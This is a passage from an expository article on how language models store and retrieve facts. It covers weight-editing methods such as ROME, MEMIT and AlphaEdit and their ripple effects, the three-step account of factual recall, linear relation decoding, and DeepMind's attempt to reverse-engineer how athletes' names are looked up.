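Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in GPT-style models, both for factual recall and for choosing between two names. They also showed that a patch along one direction has roughly the same effect as some rank-one edit of the weights. An edit can therefore succeed through a dormant pathway even if the layer doesn't store the fact. This doesn't prove that the Eiffel Tower edit works that way, but we can't assume that it doesn't. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in every MLP layer that lies between two components exchanging the relevant information, which would explain why ROME works in so many layers.

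The same problem arises with edits to attention heads that are meant to make a model more truthful. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) picked 24 single heads at random and searched for the best possible edit to each. Five of these edits worked as well as editing a larger set of heads, though none of the five heads scored highly when probed for truthfulness. A strong enough search will find edits that work in many places, and five different heads can't each be *the* location of truthfulness.

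### Facts that should change with the edit

Moving the tower to Rome has consequences. The tower should now be in Italy, and the people in the streets around it should mostly speak Italian. Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test for them. Its six criteria can be put in terms of the tower:

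| Criterion | What should happen after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | The tower is in Italy, because Rome is |
| Compositionality I | The mayor of the tower's city is the mayor of Rome |
| Compositionality II | The best-known landmark named after Gustave Eiffel is in Rome |
| Subject aliasing | "La dame de fer", a nickname for the tower, is in Rome too |
| Preservation | Where a relation has several right answers, the others remain |
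| Relation specificity | The tower's height stays the same |

Methods that edit a model's weights often changed the chosen fact without changing what follows from it. A simple method that leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt got the best results. So the models could work out at least some of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt, but they often failed to when it was only in the edited weights.

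A LessWrong post, *But is it really in Rome?*, shows the problem with an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, mostly using GPT-2. The edit works if the prompt contains "Eiffel Tower". If the prompt asks about a famous landmark in Rome instead, the model writes about the Colosseum, and if it asks about Paris, the model still places the tower there. After another edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's native language to English, the model answered "English" when the prompt named her and "French" when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

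These failures follow from how ROME works. The edit acts when a key similar to k* appears, and k* comes from the activations at the end of the subject's name. A prompt about Rome that never mentions the tower needn't produce such a key. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) similarly attributes unwanted changes mainly to correlations in the model's internal space. An edit spreads to subjects with overlapping keys, like the Arc de Triomphe in the example, which are not necessarily the subjects whose facts should logically change. The LessWrong post describes an edit about where cheese comes from that changed the answers for some individual cheeses but not for "fromage", the French word for cheese. It also repeats a report that a model edited to place the Louvre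 in Rome completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome".

The second kind of compositionality is difficult for another reason. To find the city of the best-known landmark named after Gustave Eiffel, a model has to identify the landmark before it can look up the city. If it doesn't identify the tower until layer 20, an edit in layer 18 comes too early to help, because information can't flow back to a lower layer. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) studies models with a separate memory that both steps can read. One memory component holds nearly all the weight for a fact (0.93 to 0.98), and the paper checks that the second step of a two-step question reads the same component. Without this sharing, there is no reason to expect one edit to change the answers to both one-step and two-step questions. An ordinary transformer doesn't guarantee that sharing, and might need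 copies of the tower's location in several layers.

Facts learned through ordinary training can also fail to spread, so this failure in ROME's edits doesn't show that ROME writes to the wrong place. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on new biomedical and academic facts. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 memorised 99.6 percent of the biomedical facts but answered only 12.4 percent of the questions that chained two of them together. Copying the model's own vector for the subject from one layer to another, using the most effective choice of layers, raised the score to 50.4 percent. The model had the fact in a form it could use, but in the wrong layer for the second step. An edit's failure to spread is therefore weak evidence about where the original fact was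 stored, though it does show that a model can answer direct questions about a fact that isn't available to the rest of its computation.

### Many edits in a row

Each edit slightly disturbs other keys, and the disturbances add up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied edits to GPT-J one after another. With ROME, new edits kept succeeding while answers about similar subjects steadily got worse, until the model suddenly collapsed. With MEMIT, the model lasted longer before collapsing, but some edits failed along the way.

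The sudden collapses may be weak evidence about how models store facts. They come from disabling edits, single edits with ROME that break the model. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) presents a revised version of the algorithm intended to prevent them. The gradual damage is more informative. If each fact had its own weights, one could change thousands of facts without affecting the rest. We would expect gradual damage if facts share weights and have overlapping keys, though a poor editing method could also cause it in a model that stored its facts separately.

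Newer editors are designed to reduce the overlap. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) changes only a few neurons for each fact. On GPT-J it still worked at 800 edits, though less well than for single facts, while ROME was already performing poorly at 100. The paper interprets this as a result of its finer localisation, but smaller changes would do less damage even if the chosen neurons had no special connection to the fact.

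AlphaEdit, also from 2025, instead takes a sample of keys whose values should stay the same and allows changes only in directions at right angles to all of them. These directions are free to edit because changes along them add nothing to the layer's output for the protected keys. In the two-neuron example, protecting the Louvre's key (0, 1) still allows the original edit to the tower. Protecting the Arc de Triomphe's key as well rules out every edit, because the two keys span the whole plane. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but the number of free directions is still limited. AlphaEdit also treats a direction as free if the sampled keys hardly use it, so an edit may affect facts outside the sample whose keys use it more.

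In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, the independent researchers Suresh and Hariharan (2026) tested how far the protection extends. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, they confirmed the original success rates, measuring 99.3 percent on the edited prompts and 93.4 percent on paraphrases. But the score for similar subjects fell from 89.5 to 69.0 percent, about as far as in the original AlphaEdit results. This drop doesn't contradict the mathematical guarantee, which covers only the sampled keys, but it is a large loss for someone who wants to edit a fact about the Eiffel Tower without changing facts about the Arc de Triomphe.

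Suresh and Hariharan then tried up to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000, the most tested in the original paper, and deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also made models worse at general language tasks and at refusing unsafe requests. Results on newer model families, including Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, were uneven, which the researchers attribute to design differences that the editing method doesn't account for. Editing methods have gone from handling tens of edits to thousands in a few years, but large numbers of edits still damage models, and a method that works on GPT-J may not work on a more recent model.

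It is less clear whether they have made progress on ripple effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran 100 RippleEdits cases on models that fill in text in any order, and on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 for comparison. The benchmark checks an edit's consequences only if the edit itself succeeded, which left between 18 and 99 cases, depending on the model and method. An editor that succeeds only on the 18 easiest facts may therefore look better at ripple effects than one that succeeds on 99. The paper draws no strong conclusion from its scores, which seems right.

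### What a successful edit proves

Defenders of localised storage can reasonably reply that ROME does not work equally well everywhere. Its edits generalise best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, while edits to late attention only make the model parrot the new fact. This pattern would not appear if any intervention could produce any behaviour. The freezing test in causal tracing also points to the middle MLP layers, and it doesn't depend on editing. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) still counts ROME and MEMIT as strong evidence that localised changes can edit at least some kinds of knowledge. It adds that researchers have concentrated on facts because they are the easiest case, so the result may not extend to other things a model learns.

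The reply is convincing about the route. When an edit at "Tower" changes the answer in many different sentences, later layers must be using the vector at that position to produce the tower's location. The edit also shows that the layer's keys distinguish the tower from most other landmarks, since otherwise the model would place those landmarks in Rome too.

But neither point establishes that the layer held "Paris" before the edit. ROME's formula subtracts Wk*, the layer's current output for the tower, and adds v*. Suppose every entry of W in the two-neuron example had been zero, so that this layer stored nothing about any landmark and the model got "Paris" from somewhere else. ROME would have added (0, 5) instead of (−5, +5), and the layer's output for the tower would still have become (0, 5). If v* was strong enough to outweigh the "Paris" coming from elsewhere, the model would have answered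 "Rome", and the edit would have scored just as well. To find out whether training put the tower's location in W, we have to examine what W supplied for the tower before the edit.

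## The steps by which a stored fact reaches the answer

Edits at the word "Tower" work because later layers use the vector there, but the edits don't show how those layers get from that vector to an answer at the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues proposed the account with the most support so far in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). In their account, the model completes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" in three steps.

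1. In the early and middle layers, the MLP layers at "Tower" add many attributes of the landmark to the residual stream, such as Paris, France and iron. Geva and colleagues call this enrichment.
2. Attention heads bring information about the relation from the words "is in the country" to the final position, "of".
3. In later layers, attention heads at "of" attend to "Tower" and extract the attribute that matches the relation, "France".

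### Evidence for the three steps

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly. To find out in which layers information reaches the final position, they stopped that position from attending to chosen earlier words in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL or five of GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The order was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence, so the final position seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject.

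To test for enrichment, researchers applied the logit lens at the last subject token and took the 50 highest-ranked words. They measured the share of these words that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent, whereas the average of the subject's original embeddings gave only 4.1 percent in GPT-2 XL. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88 percent, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30 percent.

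This is a crude measure, since a word can appear in an article about the Eiffel Tower without being an attribute of the tower. The enriched vector also contains wrong associations. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2 XL's list included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The model seems to retrieve many related words, and the later steps have to handle the wrong ones.

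To study extraction, Geva and colleagues read out what each attention layer adds at the final position. In 68.2 percent of GPT-2 XL's prompts, at least one attention layer's top-ranked word was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP layers. The attention figure fell to 30.2 percent when the final position could not attend to the subject. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average at the subject but first in the attention output, so the heads were doing more than copying whatever was most prominent at the subject. Extraction also depended on enrichment, since giving the attention layers the subject's vectors from an early layer lowered the extraction rate by up to half.

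These results support the account as a description of what usually happens. But in almost a third of prompts, no attention layer's output ranked the answer first, so either the answer took another route or it emerged only from the sum of several layers' outputs.

The attention heads' own weights also seem to hold some of the facts. Multiplying a head's matrices by the embedding matrix on both sides gives a table of which words the head would turn into which others. For 30.2 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, some head's table had the answer among its top ten words for part of the subject's name. Such a head may turn "Eiffel" into "France" without needing an MLP layer to supply the country. The table is only approximate, because heads normally receive enriched vectors and not raw embeddings. But the result fits with the findings of Hochman and colleagues, who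 call the view that facts are in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading".

### Relations that behave like one linear map

Extraction involves many heads in many layers, but its overall effect may be simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried to replace everything between the enriched subject and the final vector with one formula per relation:

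final vector ≈ β W s + b

Here s is the vector at "Tower" in a middle layer. The matrix W and the vector b belong to the relation "is in the country of" and stay the same for every landmark. The unembedding matrix should turn the result for the tower's vector into "France" and the result for the Colosseum's vector into "Italy". A different W and b would give each landmark's city instead.

To obtain W, Hernandez and colleagues measured how the model's final vector changes when s changes slightly, and averaged the resulting slopes over eight example subjects. They did not train W to give right answers. The slopes underestimated how far the final vector moves, so the researchers multiplied W by a constant β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J.

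Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model already got right. For 48 percent of the relations, the formula gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. It worked poorly on the subjects' original embeddings, which is further evidence that enrichment matters. The fit was worst for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method they tried reproduced more than 6 percent of its answers. They suggest that there may be too many such names for the model to encode them linearly in a single layer. There are only about 200 countries, so the Eiffel Tower prompt should be one of the easier cases.

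A formula can imitate a model without describing how it works. To check this, Hernandez and colleagues ran the formula backwards. If o is the final vector for one answer and o′ for another, then the change

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

should turn the tower's vector into one that yields "Italy". (They used an approximate inverse, because the exact one is unstable.) For the relations they examined in detail, adding Δs changed the model's answer about as reliably as substituting another subject's vector. Relations on which the formula predicted well were also those on which these edits succeeded, with a correlation of 0.84. But they chose the layer for each relation to make the edits work as well as possible, and the agreement was weaker when they chose it to make the predictions accurate.

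More recently, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes to predict the answer's output embedding from the subject's vector, then tested them on new subjects. A right answer scored 1 if the probe ranked it first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. The average at the best layer was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.56 for buildings and 0.44 for films. These scores are far above chance, because the probe ranked the right answer against the whole vocabulary. They show that the enriched vector often contains the answer in linear form. They are weaker evidence about how the model itself retrieves the answer, because the probes learned their maps from examples.

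### Adding up weak contributions

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that extraction is less selective than Geva and colleagues' third step suggests. That step makes it sound as if the heads take only "France" from the tower's vector. Chughtai and colleagues studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model, with 106 handwritten prompts. For each attention head, they calculated how much it adds directly to the logit of each possible answer, and how much of that comes from the subject's words or the relation's words.

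*Subject heads* get at least ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. They add facts about the subject whether or not those facts answer the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". *Relation heads* are the reverse. When the prompt is about which country a landmark is in, they promote many countries, almost regardless of the landmark. *Mixed heads* draw on both the subject and the relation. The MLP layers at the final position also promote many countries, without favouring the right one.

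An invented example shows how these contributions can give the right answer.

| Contribution to the logit | France | Italy | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Relation heads | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed heads | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| MLP layers at "of" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 9.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |

The subject heads alone would make "Paris" the top answer. The relation heads and the MLP layers don't favor either France or Italy over the other. Adding all the contributions together gives France a probability of 96 percent among these three words. Without the mixed heads, France would still get 84 percent, although none of the remaining components alone puts it ahead of both Paris and Italy. France scores highest because it is the only one of the three that is both a country and associated with the tower.

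The real model's ranking for this prompt looks like the result of such a sum. "France" came first, followed by "Belgium", which is the wrong country, and "Paris", which is correctly associated with the subject but isn't a country. Across all the prompts, subject heads contributed 18 percent of the answer's logit, relation heads 24 percent, mixed heads 27 percent and MLP layers 30 percent. These figures exclude several components that lower the logit.

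A component's contribution to one logit can understate its importance. For the seven landmarks in the country prompts, Chughtai and colleagues removed only what the relation heads add directly to the output. The average loss rose from 0.51 to about 4.1, which means the right answer's typical probability fell from about 60 percent to under 2 percent. Removing the subject heads' direct contribution raised the loss only to about 1.8, or a probability of 17 percent. So the relation heads, which carry no information about the landmark, mattered more here than the subject heads, which read its attributes. Presumably, without the relation heads' direct contribution, countries no longer scored high enough above other words associated with the landmark.

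This changes the account of extraction more than the accounts of the other two steps. Geva and colleagues attribute selection to attention heads, but some of it happens only when the contributions are added in the final sum. The mixed heads come closest to Geva and colleagues' description. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the line between mixed heads and the others is fuzzy, and their sample was small. They found similar heads in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model, though preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

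The account also helps explain the reversal curse, the failure of models trained on "A is B" to learn "B is A". Heads that extract "France" from the tower's vector work in only one direction, so strengthening them would not help the model name the tower when the prompt describes a famous iron landmark in France.

### Circuits for facts, and prompts that contradict them

If both attention and MLP layers contribute to recall, a recall circuit should include both. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) looked for such a circuit for each kind of fact. It built each circuit from facts that GPT-2 Medium recalled correctly, then read every component's output with the logit lens. To test whether each circuit was enough for recall, it ran the circuit alone on other facts and compared the results with those of the full model and a random circuit.

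The test counted an answer as correct if it was among the ten highest-ranked words, which is lenient when the question asks for a landmark's country. A circuit that had kept the relation heads but lost most of its information about the tower might well rank "France" in the top ten, since France is one of the most frequently mentioned countries. Knowledge circuits are therefore more useful for finding which components work together than for showing that those components hold a particular fact. According to *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), researchers have since used knowledge circuits to follow how models acquire knowledge and to design new editing methods.

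A complete account also has to cover prompts that contradict what the model has stored. Suppose the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of Italy. The Eiffel Tower is in the country of". Recall favours "France", but copying from the prompt, as induction heads do, favours "Italy". In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) traced the logits of both answers through the layers and changed the attention paid to particular words. They found positions where changing the attention effectively controlled how strongly one of the two mechanisms competed.

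In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B. In both models, attention influenced the outcome more than the MLP layers did, and some heads specialised in one side of the competition. The heads were much less specialised in the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the evidence that recall involves distinct kinds of head comes from older models, so it may not apply to newer ones.

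A prompt that contradicts a stored fact may leave the fact available. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that each stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked about the same fact. The model ranked the true answer first only 2 percent of the time. But when they applied the linear map for the relation to the vector at the last mention of the subject, the true answer came first 54 percent of the time and was in the top three 71 percent of the time. The information was often still in that vector, although something later overrode it.

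### Directly to France or by way of Paris

The three-step account doesn't specify whether a model stores "France" with the Eiffel Tower and retrieves it in one lookup, or first finds "Paris" and then looks up the city's country. Seeing "Paris" among the top answers doesn't show which happens, because subject heads add "Paris" whether or not the model uses it to find the country. Chughtai and colleagues also found single heads that handle "France" and "Paris" together.

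Models can combine two facts without writing down the intermediate answer. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To complete this one, the model must identify Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother. The researchers first tested whether the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" made the model recall Wonder internally, and then whether strengthening that recall made the model use more of its stored information about him.

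For some types of relation, more than 80 percent of prompts showed evidence of the full two-step route. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second. The Dallas-to-Austin circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku is another example of a two-step route.

Yang and colleagues' prompts describe the intermediate person without naming him, so the model has to identify him somehow. The Eiffel Tower prompt doesn't require the model to identify a city. Even with prompts designed for two steps, a model may reach the right answer by a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) points out that a model can learn to connect the first subject with the final answer if the two often occur together in training. "Eiffel Tower" and "France" must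 occur together very often, so a direct association is the simplest explanation here, though the model may also be able to reach "France" through Paris.

The intermediate step can involve several candidates at once. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024) found that when a question depends on the colour of something, the middle layers can represent yellow, brown and green together. By analogy, a model might represent several plausible cities for a landmark, with each supporting its own country. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines whether the steps follow the order of the layers. The two routes could also run in parallel, with one adding to the logit of "France" based on the tower and the other adding to it based on Paris.

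Editing a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome often fails to make it say that the tower is in Italy. This is only weak evidence that the model stores the tower's country directly, because facts learned through ordinary training can also fail to carry over to related facts. A more informative test would edit the country of Paris and then ask the model which country the city's landmarks are in. If the answer stayed the same for the Eiffel Tower but changed for an obscure Parisian chapel, the model would probably be storing the tower's country directly and deriving the chapel's from its city.

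### Readable information that the model may not use

A researcher might train a probe on the vectors of many landmarks and find that it can read the Eiffel Tower's latitude and longitude. This result alone can't show that the model finds the country by looking up the tower's position on an internal map.

A small invented example shows why. Suppose that the vector has one feature for Paris and another for Rome, each either 0 or 1. A probe can learn the formula

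latitude = 48.9 × Paris + 41.9 × Rome

The probe returns a latitude of 48.9 degrees for the Eiffel Tower and 41.9 for the Colosseum, and it will also work for other landmarks in either city. But the model has stored only the names of the cities, and the probe has supplied the numbers. Testing the probe on landmarks in cities left out of its training would reduce this problem. If it still worked, the vector would probably contain real geographical information.

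Even then, the model might never use that information to answer the question. It could find the country through a separate association and retain the coordinates because they help with other predictions, such as which places are nearby. To test whether the model uses the coordinates, the researcher would have to shift the tower's vector until the probe's output matched Rome's coordinates, then check whether the model answered "Italy" more often than after random shifts of the same size. Hernandez and colleagues tested their linear maps for relations in a similar way, but coordinates would need a separate test.

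Wei, Fang and colleagues measured this gap directly in *From Parameters to Answers* (September 2026), using countries and continents. They asked Qwen 2.5 3B, which has 36 layers, questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" and recorded the vector at the end of the question. For a pair such as Kenya and China, they took the difference between the two vectors and removed the part that their measurements associated with Africa, Asia or Europe. They also removed a direction associated with choosing between two items in a prompt. The remaining direction mainly distinguished which country the question was about. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the equivalent would be a direction that distinguishes the tower from the Trevi Fountain but not France from Italy.

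This direction identified the right member of the pair in every new wording, at every layer. Removing it harmed the answer more than random changes of the same size did, but only from layer 28 onwards. In the earlier layers, which make up most of the network, the information was perfectly readable but had no detectable effect on the answer, so a probe alone could not have distinguished these layers from the later ones.

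### How far the stages overlap

Wei and colleagues' results also complicate the idea that retrieval has separate stages. At layer 21, the country direction began a sustained rise relative to the rest of the vector. By then, their measure of continent information already favoured the right continent for 69.8 percent of questions. That share reached 96.9 percent at layer 28 and 100 percent only at layer 33. So the answer was still forming when information about which country to look up began to influence it.

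The country direction had a limited influence on the answers. The right answer was ahead on all 96 questions before the intervention, and it stayed ahead on all of them, by a smaller margin, when Wei and colleagues removed the direction at layer 32. Reversing the direction, so that it pointed to the other country, changed 15 of the 96 answers, while replacing the whole vector changed all 96. Reversal also moved the continent information in the last layer towards the other country's continent, but removal had no clear effect on it. This is evidence that reversing the direction can steer later retrieval, but not that the model needs the direction to retrieve the continent.

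The researchers compared Qwen with Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B using related questions that named two countries. Gemma showed an overlap partly similar to Qwen's, while Llama had no sustained range of layers where the direction mattered. In all three models, however, removing the information about the answer kept harming the answer into the late layers. A change derived from prompts that required "Africa" or "Asia" also worked on prompts that required "African" or "Asian", but it failed on ten of the 11 arbitrary code systems that the models could otherwise use correctly. The continent information is therefore more than a preference for one word, but it doesn't work with every form of answer.

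These findings support Geva and colleagues' distinction between information about what to retrieve and the retrieved attribute itself. They also show that one stage can begin before the previous one finishes. Wei and colleagues changed the country and kept the relation fixed, so they could not test whether the relation reaches the end of the question before the subject does. They looked only at the end of the question, so they did not observe enrichment at the country's name. They also studied only one relation and fitted their continent measurements on six countries, so the results may not generalise.

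### How the components change during training

Most of this evidence comes from finished models, but in *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) examined 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B as well as its final version. OLMo-7B is an open model with 1,024 attention heads. For each snapshot, they traced every prediction backwards and kept the components whose contribution exceeded a set threshold. They then classified each component by whether it contributed to text in general, to names and answers, to answers for one relation, or only to the answers for particular facts.

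Hakimi and colleagues found that the number of active heads grew from 113 in the first snapshot to 423 in the final model. Most of the early heads were general, and these increased from 94 to 233. Heads specific to a relation's answers increased from 8 to 78, and heads specific to particular facts from 11 to 99. This fits Chughtai and colleagues' distinction between heads that serve a whole relation and heads that depend on the subject, although the two papers define their categories differently.

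OLMo also seems to learn what kind of answer a relation needs before it learns which answer belongs to which subject. It reached 80 percent accuracy on facts about places after about 104 billion tokens of training, but needed about 293 billion for facts whose answers are people's names. It often had the right name in its top ten well before it reliably ranked that name first. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) found a clearer version of this sequence in a small artificial model, which for a while gave equal probability to all eight answers that suited the relation, whatever the subject. At the equivalent stage, a language model would complete the Eiffel Tower prompt with a country, but not reliably the right one.

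The roles of individual heads were much less stable than the overall pattern. Among fact-specific heads, the overlap between the last snapshot and the final model was only 0.2, where 1 means the same heads. That snapshot came after 838 billion of about 2,731 billion training tokens, so the heads could still change during the more than two-thirds of training that remained. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) also found that when models continued training on new facts, the share of relation heads in their circuits fell and heads that move information to the end of the prompt emerged, after which the proportions settled.

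Hakimi and colleagues found evidence that the MLP layers were more stable than the attention heads, which would fit if MLP layers hold most of the stored associations and attention adapts to retrieve them. They present this as a hint, and their method measures components' contributions without testing what happens when one is removed. Still, the turnover among heads limits what a list of them can explain, because a researcher who finds the heads that bring "France" to the end of the prompt in one version of a model may have to find them again after more training, even if the model's answer stays the same.

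## Whether the lookup can be read from the weights

When a model processes "Eiffel Tower", its early and middle layers usually make "France" readable from the vector at "Tower". It is much harder to find the rule by which the weights of those layers turn the name into the country. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) made one of the most thorough attempts in *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They narrowed the search considerably but did not find the rule.

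### Narrowing the lookup to five layers

The team chose a simpler kind of fact than the location of a landmark. Given an athlete's name, the open model Pythia 2.8B had to predict whether the athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. The prompts had the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", preceded by one example about golf. The team kept 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 percent. They set this threshold to exclude lucky guesses, since random guessing among three sports would be right a third of the time.

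Names of people are a good test because neither the first name nor the surname is enough to identify someone. Adam Smith shares his first name with Adam Driver and his surname with Will Smith, but you can't learn anything about him from knowing about them. You can rarely infer a person's sport from their name, so the model must have memorised most of the answers.

As Google DeepMind's second post describes, the steps largely match those that Geva, Bastings and colleagues found. Attention in layers 0 and 1 (counting from zero) assembles the name, MLP layers 2 to 6 look up the sport, and later attention heads, above all one in layer 16, extract it. The team removed whatever this process did not need:

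- It replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a simple linear read-out, calculated from the weights of that one head and the unembedding matrix. Accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 percent.
- It deleted the words before the name and switched off attention from layer 2 onwards. The read-out still gave the right sport for up to 94 percent of athletes, or 85 percent when the team applied it straight after layer 6.
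- For names of two tokens, it reduced the input to a sum of two fixed vectors, one for the first name and one for the last.

This left a small network inside the language model, with five MLP layers and about 50,000 neurons. It takes in the sum of the vectors for two names and produces a vector that gives a score for each of three sports. It was 86 percent accurate on a filtered set of athletes. The team had all of its weights and could list all of its relevant inputs, so reading a lookup from the weights should have been about as easy here as it can be in a real model.

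### How the layers might look up a name

The lookup can't be a linear formula. If one formula gave every name a basketball score by adding up a part for the first name and a part for the last, then

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

because both sides contain the same four parts. If the two real players score 1 each, the two invented people must score 1 on average as well. The layers therefore have to respond to combinations of names. A single neuron can do this. Suppose that is_Michael and is_Jordan are 1 when the name is present and 0 otherwise. Then

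ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for anyone who has only one of his names.

A separate neuron for each athlete would be easy to interpret but wasteful. Google DeepMind's simplest hypothesis was that each neuron detects the names of several athletes and immediately adds all the facts the model has stored about them, with the five layers working in parallel. This hypothesis failed every test reported in the team's third post.

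Performance dropped significantly when the team cut the connections between the MLP layers, especially those from layer 2 to later layers. If the layers worked in parallel, these cuts would not have lowered performance.

If the same neurons supplied every fact about a person, those that mattered for one fact would also matter for the others. The team found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan and replaced each neuron's activation with its average, one neuron at a time. The neurons' effects on different facts were hardly correlated. The one exception was a moderate correlation between the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympic Games, perhaps only because both answers are years.

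The last test asked where the combination of the two names takes place. For a neuron with activation a, the team calculated a quantity like

excess = a(Michael Jordan) − a(Michael Smith) − a(Keith Jordan) + a(Keith Smith)

using averages over many other names. The excess is zero if the neuron just adds up the two names and positive if it responds to the combination. Neurons that directly affected the sport did have an excess. But for the median neuron, only about 23 percent of it arose in the neuron's own activation function. Earlier layers had already combined the names.

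The alternative hypothesis was a two-stage process, similar to a hash function in computing. The early layers would scramble each name into an arbitrary-looking vector nearly perpendicular to every other, so that Michael Jordan no longer resembles Michael Smith. Later layers would then match these vectors to facts. Since scrambling requires no knowledge of athletes, the early layers should process known and unknown names alike, and a probe should read the sport no better than chance until the lookup begins. But known names produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones. The probe's accuracy also improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, although it jumped significantly between layers 4 and 5.

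One prediction did hold. If the early layers scramble names, their outputs should violate the equation for the four names above, and most MLP layers went 60 to 70 percent of the way to removing that linear structure. The early layers may therefore mostly scramble names but also add some facts. The team's evidence broadly supports this mixed hypothesis, but almost any result would be compatible with it.

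One neuron in layer 5 tended to be more active for baseball players. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on these players from 0.167 to 0.284, which lowered the typical probability of the right answer from about 85 to 75 percent. Some of the neuron's effect came from amplifying information that earlier layers had already supplied. It also responded to "goal" in "goalkeeping". So even the clearest component the team found accounts for only a small part of the lookup.

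### Why the team stopped

The team essentially gave up after six or seven months of full-time work. It admits that 1,500 facts were too few to determine what 50,000 neurons do, and that it had not ruled out an explanation. The team also trained toy networks with one or two MLP layers to give random labels to pairs of integers. These were no easier to interpret, even though the researchers knew all the data and could produce as much as they liked.

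The researchers recommended treating the early MLP layers as a larger version of the embedding table. We don't usually ask how the table produces a vector for "Tower", and we could likewise accept that these layers produce a vector for "Eiffel Tower" and study how later layers use it. One of the researchers has since described the project's results as "fairly negative" but useful as a reason to move away from ambitious reverse engineering.

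In its fourth post, Google DeepMind offers an argument for why the failure may have been unavoidable. It runs as follows.

1. When a task is pure memorisation, other examples don't help with a new one, except by showing how common each answer is. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't help you work out Donovan Mitchell's team.
2. So no property that many inputs share helps to determine the answer, unless it is the answer itself.
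3. An explanation in terms of circuits divides a computation into steps, and the results of the intermediate steps are properties of this kind.
4. Therefore the only such explanation of pure memorisation is to write out the whole table of inputs and answers.

The angles in the clock-arithmetic network mean something for every pair of numbers. But the best description of a neuron in a pure lookup might be a list of its activations for every name, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, which is exact but doesn't explain anything.

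The first premise is only partly true of most real facts, as the post acknowledges. It compares them to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be memorised. Landmarks probably fit this comparison better than athletes do. "Palazzo" suggests Italy and "Schloss" suggests a German-speaking country. Researchers could look for these shared properties inside a model. But nothing in the words "Eiffel Tower" makes France much more likely than its neighbours, so that fact may still be pure lookup.

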